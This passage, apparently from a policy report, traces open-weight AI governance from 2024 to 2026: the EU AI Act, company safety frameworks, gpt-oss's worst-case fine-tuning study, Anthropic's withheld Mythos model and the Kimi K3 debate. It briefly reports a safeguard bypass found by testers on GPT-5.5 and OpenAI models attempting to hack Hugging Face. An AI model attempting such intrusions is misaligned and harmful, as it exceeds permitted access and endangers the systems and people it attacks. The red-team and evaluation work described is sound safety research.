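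The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or similar interests. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*), and the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that many operations to train, though it was well under the American threshold.

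The cut-off exists because the exemption rests on transparency. Anyone can inspect a published model, so paperwork describing it is less necessary. But being able to inspect a model doesn't make it less dangerous, and the Act's preamble says an open licence is not enough to exempt a model with systemic risk. It adds that developers may find it harder to meet their obligations once they have published the weights.

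A developer of such a model has to notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. A developer that does all this can publish the weights. The Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is effective before the weights are published, but afterwards the Commission can only have the official download removed, and existing copies remain.

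A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which is close to a written version of the restraint norm. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code calls for open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that will use the model, because nobody can reliably monitor a model after its weights are out.

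The code also waives its security requirements for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes sense in terms of marginal risk, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But it also means that when one developer publishes a model's weights, other developers no longer have to meet those requirements for less capable models.

Mistral reportedly agreed to the code, but Meta refused. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was on the wrong path. Meta still has the underlying duties and has to show in some other way that it meets them. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can fine these developers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

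Thresholds based on computing power may cover fewer open models than lawmakers expected. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them on each token, and the usual estimate of training compute counts only the parameters in use. Leaving aside any later training, Meta would have had to train it on about 40 trillion tokens to cross the European threshold and 400 trillion to cross the Californian one. Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model, yet it may fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The European Commission, at least, can designate a model that falls below its threshold.

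### The promises made in Seoul

At the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers also agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that three of the four hadn't yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

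The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most specific pledge. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had 16 original signatories:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States
- Cohere from Canada and Mistral AI from France
- Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea
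- G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which made Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates
- Zhipu.ai from China

The UK government added more companies by February 2025. Most were large businesses, unlike BigScience or EleutherAI, but they included many of the main publishers of open weights.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would have to set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If it couldn't, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, unless that would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

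These commitments are the closest the major developers have come to a shared norm of restraint. They specify who must do what, which Jurkovich requires of a norm, and the signatories came from several countries and from both sides of the dispute over openness. But each company set its own thresholds, and the commitments included no penalty for crossing them. They mentioned weights only in a provision on protecting unreleased ones. Publishing weights presumably counts as deploying a model, though the text doesn't specify this.

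The definition of "frontier AI" left a bigger gap because it covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones. A company that published a model a year behind the leaders could say that the pledge didn't apply.

### What would stop a release

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February, a week before the Paris summit. The framework sorted models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. Meta would release a model with moderate risk. If a model gave "significant uplift", meaning it made people much better at the tasks involved, Meta would hold it back until the company had reduced the risk to moderate. If a model would "uniquely enable" an essential part of such an attack and Meta couldn't prevent this, Meta would stop developing it.

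This was a real concession from the company that had argued hardest for openness. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* called it refreshing, but complained that the framework covered only misuse by people, not the dangers of partly autonomous AI agents. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework* argued that the commitment was very vague and the bar for cyberattacks very high. Meta admitted that it had no reliable numerical measure of uplift, so senior managers would make the final judgement.

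The framework also counted only harms that people couldn't already cause with "existing tools and resources". Since those presumably included other companies' models, each new open model could make the next one easier to justify. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, fixed this by comparing a model with what people could do without any general-purpose AI. It also added loss of control over AI to the list of dangers.

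It also replaced the instruction "Do not release" for high-risk models with "Deploy with mitigations". This changed little in practice, because both versions let Meta release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. The change at the critical level, from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations", was a clearer retreat.

Other companies' frameworks deal with open weights less directly, partly because some of those companies rarely release weights. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy all set stronger precautions for models with dangerous abilities.

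| Framework | What would stop a weight release | What could allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant uplift towards a catastrophic attack | Reducing the risk to moderate |
| Meta, April 2026 | The model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, including through loss of control | Tested safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement, without adequate safeguards | Adequate safeguards; OpenAI may also relax them if a rival releases a similar model without them |
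| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No direct rule, but models with critical abilities call for stronger protection of the weights | A finding that the model lacks those abilities |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No direct rule, but models above a set level of danger need protection against theft of the weights | A finding that the model is below that level |

A company can't publish weights and also protect them from theft, so the last two frameworks implicitly rule out open release for the companies' most dangerous models. Whether Meta's and OpenAI's do so too depends on what counts as a safeguard. A published model's main safeguard is its safety training, which users can undo. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users can even weaken this training by accident when they fine-tune a model. If applied strictly, either framework should therefore stop the company from publishing a model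 that is dangerous without its safeguards.

### Which publishers kept their pledges

The promise to publish a framework by February 2025 is the easiest to check. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Cohere, which all publish some weights, met the deadline. So did xAI, though only with a draft that it expected to apply to future models. In March the non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. Mistral, IBM, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute were not among them, although all four were publishing weights. Özcan and colleagues found that by July Mistral had produced only a scheme for moderating what users type into its models, with no testing for dangerous capabilities.

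These companies could argue that their models weren't at the frontier. That might excuse them from testing a particular model, but the promise to publish a framework had no such exception. There was also little sign that the other signatories objected. Several of the companies most likely to release a strong open model had missed the deadline, and the agreement set no penalty for missing it.

Meta published a framework as promised but was less open about applying it. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, its most advanced open models so far, and Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of them against the framework Meta had published two months earlier. Meta hadn't promised one in the framework, though the Seoul commitments included transparency about how companies applied their rules. Meta may have done such an assessment privately, but outsiders couldn't tell.

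The April 2026 framework was better on this point, because in it Meta promised a report for every frontier release, open or closed, with the test results and the reasons for the decision. Meta also promised an update whenever it opened a model it had kept closed. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) said the same standards would apply to open and closed releases.

Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released on 15 October 2026, was an early test of that promise. Meta said the model had met the thresholds of what it now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It published detailed results in a model card, which was more than it had provided for Llama 4, but said the full evaluation report would be "available soon". Outsiders therefore couldn't use the full report to object before the release. Meta had also given the model extra safety training because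 its weights would be public, but didn't say in the announcement whether the model would have met the thresholds without that training.

Meta held back a stronger model, Muse Wonder. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Withholding a model for security reasons fits the restraint norm, but Wang's explanation doesn't establish that Muse Wonder had crossed one of Meta's thresholds.

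## DeepSeek, gpt-oss and Meta's change of course in 2025 and early 2026

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had first let people use o1 only four months earlier, and it kept the weights private and hid most of the model's working. DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained R1 and chose the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and sell the work. DeepSeek also allowed people to train other models on R1's output, a technique called distillation.

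### How R1 changed the argument

Much of the case for withholding weights depended on how long others would take to match the withheld model. Seger and colleagues accepted that others would eventually do so, but thought society could use the delay to prepare. For reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 cut that delay to a few months.

R1 also came from a company that had not signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek wrote almost nothing about misuse in its January paper, though it discussed safety in the version that *Nature* published in September, after peer review. American companies could still control their own models, but they could no longer assume that an attacker would wait long for a substitute.

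Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, thought people were overreacting. He wrote that month that DeepSeek's low costs fit the usual fall in the price of AI, and that the United States should tighten its controls on chip exports. These controls restrict access to computing power rather than weights, so they can slow a developer that doesn't accept the restraint norm.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, hosting the models had kept their weights private but had not fully prevented others from copying their capabilities.

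Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the attention DeepSeek received after it published its model weights showed other Chinese start-ups how open release could help them find investors and staff.

### Chinese developers follow

Alibaba began publishing the weights of its Qwen models in August 2023, before DeepSeek did the same. After DeepSeek released R1, more Chinese companies published weights, for larger models and mostly under permissive licences.

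| Developer | Model | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | MIT |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | June 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | MIT, but very large products must display the model's name |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | MIT |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | As for Kimi K2 |
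| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5 | February 2026 | MIT |

Baidu changed its position the most. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead, but in February 2025 he told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much open release helps adoption.

In a July 2024 interview, before R1 made DeepSeek famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that secrecy protects a company only briefly when a technology is changing fast. He said publishing was more a cultural act than a commercial one because it earned respect and attracted talented people. A Moonshot engineer who wrote about Kimi K2 after its release was blunter, putting reputation first, followed by help from outside developers and the pressure that publication puts on a company to build a better model.

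Webster adds a shortage of chips as a motive. American export controls made it hard for Chinese companies to serve users and train the next model at the same time, so they gave up less revenue by letting others run their models. Alibaba could also gain cloud customers if people who built on Qwen went on to rent its computers.

Developers took up the Chinese models quickly. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American ones at about 16%. On OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between hundreds of open and closed models, Chinese open models rose from about 1% of weekly use in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Both figures describe people who shop around for models and are probably more sensitive to price than the general public. Demand for the models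 also isn't evidence that the developers thought publishing them was right.

The Chinese government's role is harder to judge. Webster traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 national AI plan, so the policy predates R1. But official attention increased after R1 succeeded. Xi Jinping invited Liang to a meeting of business leaders in February 2025, and a national plan that August called for more support for open-source AI. Webster points out that the government could stop companies from publishing weights, and concludes that it hadn't considered the risk of the models released so far unacceptable. Chinese policy also gives security equal weight with development, so the government's permission to publish was always conditional.

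Some Chinese companies did not release the weights of their strongest models. Qwen3-Max was larger than any Qwen3 model Alibaba published, and Alibaba offered it only through hosted access. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published a mid-sized model but not the best models used in its Doubao chatbot.

### OpenAI publishes weights again

Eleven days after R1 came out, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a new strategy. He added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. In March OpenAI promised to publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. It postponed the release twice, the second time in July, when Altman said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests because it couldn't take the weights back once they were out.

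On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the larger one came close to o4-mini, one of the company's hosted models, and could run on a single data-centre chip. The smaller one needed only 16 gigabytes of memory. Two days later OpenAI launched a better model, GPT-5, and kept its weights private.

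Altman told CNBC that month that Chinese competition had been one factor. He expected that without an American alternative, people would build mostly on Chinese open models. His argument in the October 2022 email was different. He had wanted to publish a model partly to discourage others from releasing similar ones, but by 2025 others had already released them.

### The worst-case study

Developers of open models had usually tested only the version they were about to publish, for instance by counting how often it refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that attackers can alter a published model. They made versions of gpt-oss-120b that were as dangerous as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a skilled and well-funded attacker might achieve. OpenAI did not publish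 these versions. Seger and colleagues had recommended this kind of assessment two years earlier.

The study tested whether an altered model would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. It also examined how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already do with other open models. It compared the altered model with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below High, and with open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

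| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on the other three | Clearly better on one, slightly better on another, about level with the best on two |
| Biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Cybersecurity puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
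| Attacks on simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

The altered model answered written questions about biology well, but fell far short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The alterations hardly improved its performance in cybersecurity, mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and stopped too early. OpenAI did not try to increase the model's ability to improve AI systems, the third danger in its framework, because it thought the model was far below the framework's High level in that area.

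OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered versions were below High. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss would add slightly, at most, to the biological risk from open models. They say these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

OpenAI's marginal-risk finding depended partly on timing. The company first compared gpt-oss mainly with an updated version of R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. During the review, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. Once OpenAI added these models to the comparison, no open model was consistently ahead. The new releases had reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss without any change in its biological ability.

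Wallace and colleagues recognised a familiar problem with this reasoning, which is that a series of releases could gradually bring open models to a high or critical level of danger. They said developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI had done so by testing against the High threshold, so its case is stronger than one based on marginal risk alone.

Wallace and colleagues hadn't altered the rival open models, so those models' scores understated their worst case, which supports the finding that gpt-oss added little. The finding that gpt-oss was below High is less secure. The researchers acknowledged that they might not have brought out the model's full ability, and that most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

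OpenAI's attempt at capability filtering was also disappointing and apparently gave little protection. OpenAI removed hazardous biological material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that reduction. Other kinds of filtering may work better.

### What the outside reviewers said

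OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review an early draft of the study. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. Among other changes, it added a test of whether models could find faults in laboratory procedures that weren't available online.

METR (2025) later described how narrow its role had been. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the draft and the published study, though METR said its conclusions hadn't changed.

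METR's main criticism was that OpenAI had never published clear criteria for a High rating. The omission mattered because o3 was already close to the threshold. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the fourth, on correcting laboratory procedures, seemed especially important to the rating. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance. It didn't reveal them or explain how it had chosen them, so outsiders could check the scores but couldn't tell what score would have stopped the release.

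The study also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result for others to build on, which could happen without anyone intending harm.

Even so, OpenAI published more evidence for its decision to release gpt-oss than it had for GPT-2, and let outsiders criticise the work before the release. DeepSeek had offered nothing comparable when it released R1.

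### Meta keeps its best model

Meta, meanwhile, was moving away from open weights. Developers received Llama 4 poorly in April 2025, and Meta postponed its largest version, Behemoth. That summer Zuckerberg recruited a new team, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. *The New York Times* reported in July that the lab's leaders had discussed abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model instead.

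Two weeks later Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He still promised to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, but no longer treated publishing weights as the obvious way to do so.

The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. People could use it through Meta's app and website, and a few selected partners could try an API. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which any customer could use through an API. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised new open models.

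Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives no reason for keeping the weights private. It says the model was within safe margins in every category of severe risk that Meta measured, "given its deployment context". Some of the protection came from guardrails in the hosted system, which people who downloaded the weights could leave out. Meta could therefore have argued that it needed more work to make an open release safe.

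A commercial explanation fits better. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that publishing Llama did little harm to Meta's business because the company didn't sell access to its models. That reasoning applied less once Meta was testing an API. Meta had also spent heavily on its new team and said it could match Llama 4's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power, which gave it an advantage worth keeping from competitors.

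### Muse Glimmer and a partial return

Meta began publishing weights again on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that the 30-billion-parameter model could run on a computer with a single consumer graphics card. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which was more permissive than any Llama licence, and had trained it by distillation from the larger, closed Muse Spark.

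Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. He repeated his old argument that a few companies shouldn't control powerful AI, and put more emphasis on competition with China. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted Washington to remove obstacles facing American ones, including disadvantages in training data. Nolan thinks Meta may also have wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell behind, and to reassure investors.

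Meta also made a new promise about safety. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that an independent board would have the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. Under Meta's first framework, senior managers made the final decision.

The essay contained a promise to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model Meta offered. Meta released them in October as Muse Spark Open, which it said could run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. By then the model was no longer Meta's best, because Muse Wonder had come out three days earlier (AiSeek, 2026). In 2024 Meta had published the weights of its strongest model on the day it announced the model. By late 2026 it was publishing the weights of models weaker than its best, as Google and OpenAI did.

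### Belief, imitation, policy or price

Openness easily meets the adoption test in China, where most of the leading developers published large models within about a year of R1. Baidu's reversal looks like the imitation that Finnemore and Sikkink expect in a norm cascade. A more limited practice spread in the United States, where OpenAI and Meta decided that they should have an open model, which is a weaker commitment than believing that models in general should be open.

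The companies did defend openness on moral grounds. Liang spoke of a culture of sharing, Zuckerberg warned of concentrated power, and OpenAI talked about building AI on democratic values. But the patriotic version of the argument supports releases only by one's own side, so it gives an American who wants the world to build on American models no reason to welcome Chinese models such as Kimi or Qwen.

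Companies that withheld model weights faced some pressure. Altman's remark about history is good evidence of this, because he was admitting fault under a standard he could have rejected. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed Muse Spark a pivot from Meta's open-source strategy, and Zuckerberg evidently felt he should promise open models later. But the pressure had little financial effect. Meta's shares rose 6% the day it launched Muse Spark.

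The companies have a weaker record of releasing weights when doing so hurts their business. Meta stopped publishing its best models once it had a stronger commercial reason to keep them, and Alibaba and OpenAI also withheld theirs. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu published models at or near their best, but they had less to lose than OpenAI would have because they were short of chips and needed attention. Still, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that some open-weight developers had trouble raising money because investors saw less profit in models anyone could have for free.

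On this evidence, open weights spread in 2025 more as a practice that developers copied than as a norm they believed in. Imitation best explains why so many Chinese developers released weights when they did. Low prices, the freedom to adapt a model and the ability to keep private data in-house explain much of the demand. Government support helped in both countries, but much of it came after R1 had succeeded. Belief in openness probably mattered most at DeepSeek, whose founder had defended open release before it made the company famous. Developers who released weights mainly to copy DeepSeek's success have less reason to continue if their best models become valuable enough to sell, or if their governments begin to see those models as dangerous.

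## The withheld Mythos model and the fight over open weights, April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day before Meta introduced the closed Muse Spark, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to offer to the general public. Anthropic said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company already kept the weights of its leading models private, and this time it also withheld hosted access from nearly everyone.

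### Project Glasswing

Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and feared that some people would use them unsafely. It also lacked safeguards good enough to block the most dangerous requests. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, so that they could fix flaws before attackers searched for them with similar models.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of access. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, could use the model for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. All of them used the model through hosted services, so Anthropic kept the weights. It offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.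 It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report its findings within 90 days.

The "responsible disclosure" analogy that OpenAI used for GPT-2 fits Mythos Preview much better, because much of the danger came from specific flaws that identifiable people could fix during the delay.

Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before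 Anthropic described them.

### More flaws than people could fix

In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and finding flaws in them was easier than dealing with those flaws afterward.

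| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as genuine | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as genuine and that severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (including some unchecked) | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Most maintainers still had time left in the usual 90 days before Anthropic would publish a flaw, so the company expected many more patches. But some were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The delay could protect people only from flaws that someone fixed in time.

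In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing the details. Some of this secrecy was justified, because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises an outside test by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), which had models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This supports Anthropic's fear of what attackers could do with the model, but it doesn't settle Schneier's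 point, since attacking a network is different from finding unknown flaws.

The comparison with GPT-2 mostly favours Anthropic. OpenAI withheld weights that other laboratories would normally have published, whereas Anthropic withheld hosted access that it would normally have sold. OpenAI acted on a forecast about fake news and spam, and nine months later it had found little misuse. Anthropic had a list of real flaws, many of which others had confirmed. Neither head start was long. Researchers at Brown published a full-size copy of GPT-2 after six months, and OpenAI published the original after nine. Within about four months of the Mythos announcement, four publicly available closed models, possibly including some of Anthropic's own, had completed The Last Ones. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had also completed it, but only once in ten attempts, so Mythos Preview still had some lead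 over open-weight models.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, released its new model to the public in April. It trained GPT-5.5 to refuse worrying security requests, with exceptions for users it had vetted. UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a general way around these safeguards, which OpenAI said it then fixed. Anthropic kept its restrictions but announced on 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that about 150 more organisations would get access. It predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access, so Glasswing passes the test of cost better than OpenAI's hosting of GPT-3 did, though the publicity was probably worth a good deal.

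In June the US government itself began to hold back hosted models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the seriousness of a security problem the White House had raised, and that export controls then forced its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which the company decided to release in stages. Officials could do this because a company can switch off a model it hosts, which is not possible with weights that people have already downloaded.

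### Kimi K3 and the debate in Washington

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the model had 2.8 trillion parameters and cost far less to use than comparable models. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of web programming, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But Moonshot itself said that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", as quoted by Lawfare.

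UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 before the promised release of its weights. On 23 July they reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it was well behind the best American models. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. In 41 exercises based on real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

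Still, K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from its one complete run that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the run provides little evidence about well-protected companies. Advocates of restraint had long wanted this kind of testing before release, but the two institutes had no authority over Moonshot and could only publish their results.

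Some American officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open models since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans from that year. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would bar American access to them without a licence, and drafted supply-chain rules against their models. Other officials considered a public warning, or an order making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared the plans would slow innovation blocked them all, but some of those colleagues had left by the time K3 appeared.

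The administration was also weighing its relations with China. In June, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing The New York Times, reports that after K3's launch senior officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models.

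In public, officials mostly accused Moonshot of theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". He accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable in this way, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's. The charge of theft would be just as serious if Moonshot had kept K3's weights private, so officials could attack a Chinese company while still praising open models.

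The administration then backed away from a ban and focused on making American models more competitive. In early August it completed a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The White House put off the question of Chinese models.

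*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Washington was turning to narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases. It left the published weights alone but tightened controls on chips, which was making new weights harder to produce. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

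### The letter of 24 July

While officials were discussing a ban, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from 25 companies and groups. The signatories argued that open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices. They said customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and competition would spread the gains from AI more widely. They asked the government to provide computing power and shared training resources, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

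They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a released model and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also argued that a few closed models would be single points of failure whose faults outsiders might not detect. An incident that week gave the argument about defenders some support. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, which used open-weight models in its defence.

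The letter never mentions China, although possible restrictions on Chinese models prompted it. It refers to American leadership throughout, so its relevance to Kimi K3 is somewhat unclear. A government could follow most of the letter's advice and still block foreign models. But many American companies had begun to use cheap Chinese models, so a ban would also have hurt some of the letter's likely supporters.

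Most of the 25 had something to gain.

| First signatories | Likely interest in open weights |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, Dell Technologies | They sell the machines that people use to run downloaded models |
| Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | They make, publish or distribute open models |
| Box, CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | They can build or sell services on models from many suppliers, and cheap models lower their costs |
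| Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | They invest in start-ups that use or make models |
| American Innovators Network, Arena, Linux Foundation, Mariana Minerals, Mozilla | Mixed, including advocacy for start-ups and a long commitment to open-source software |

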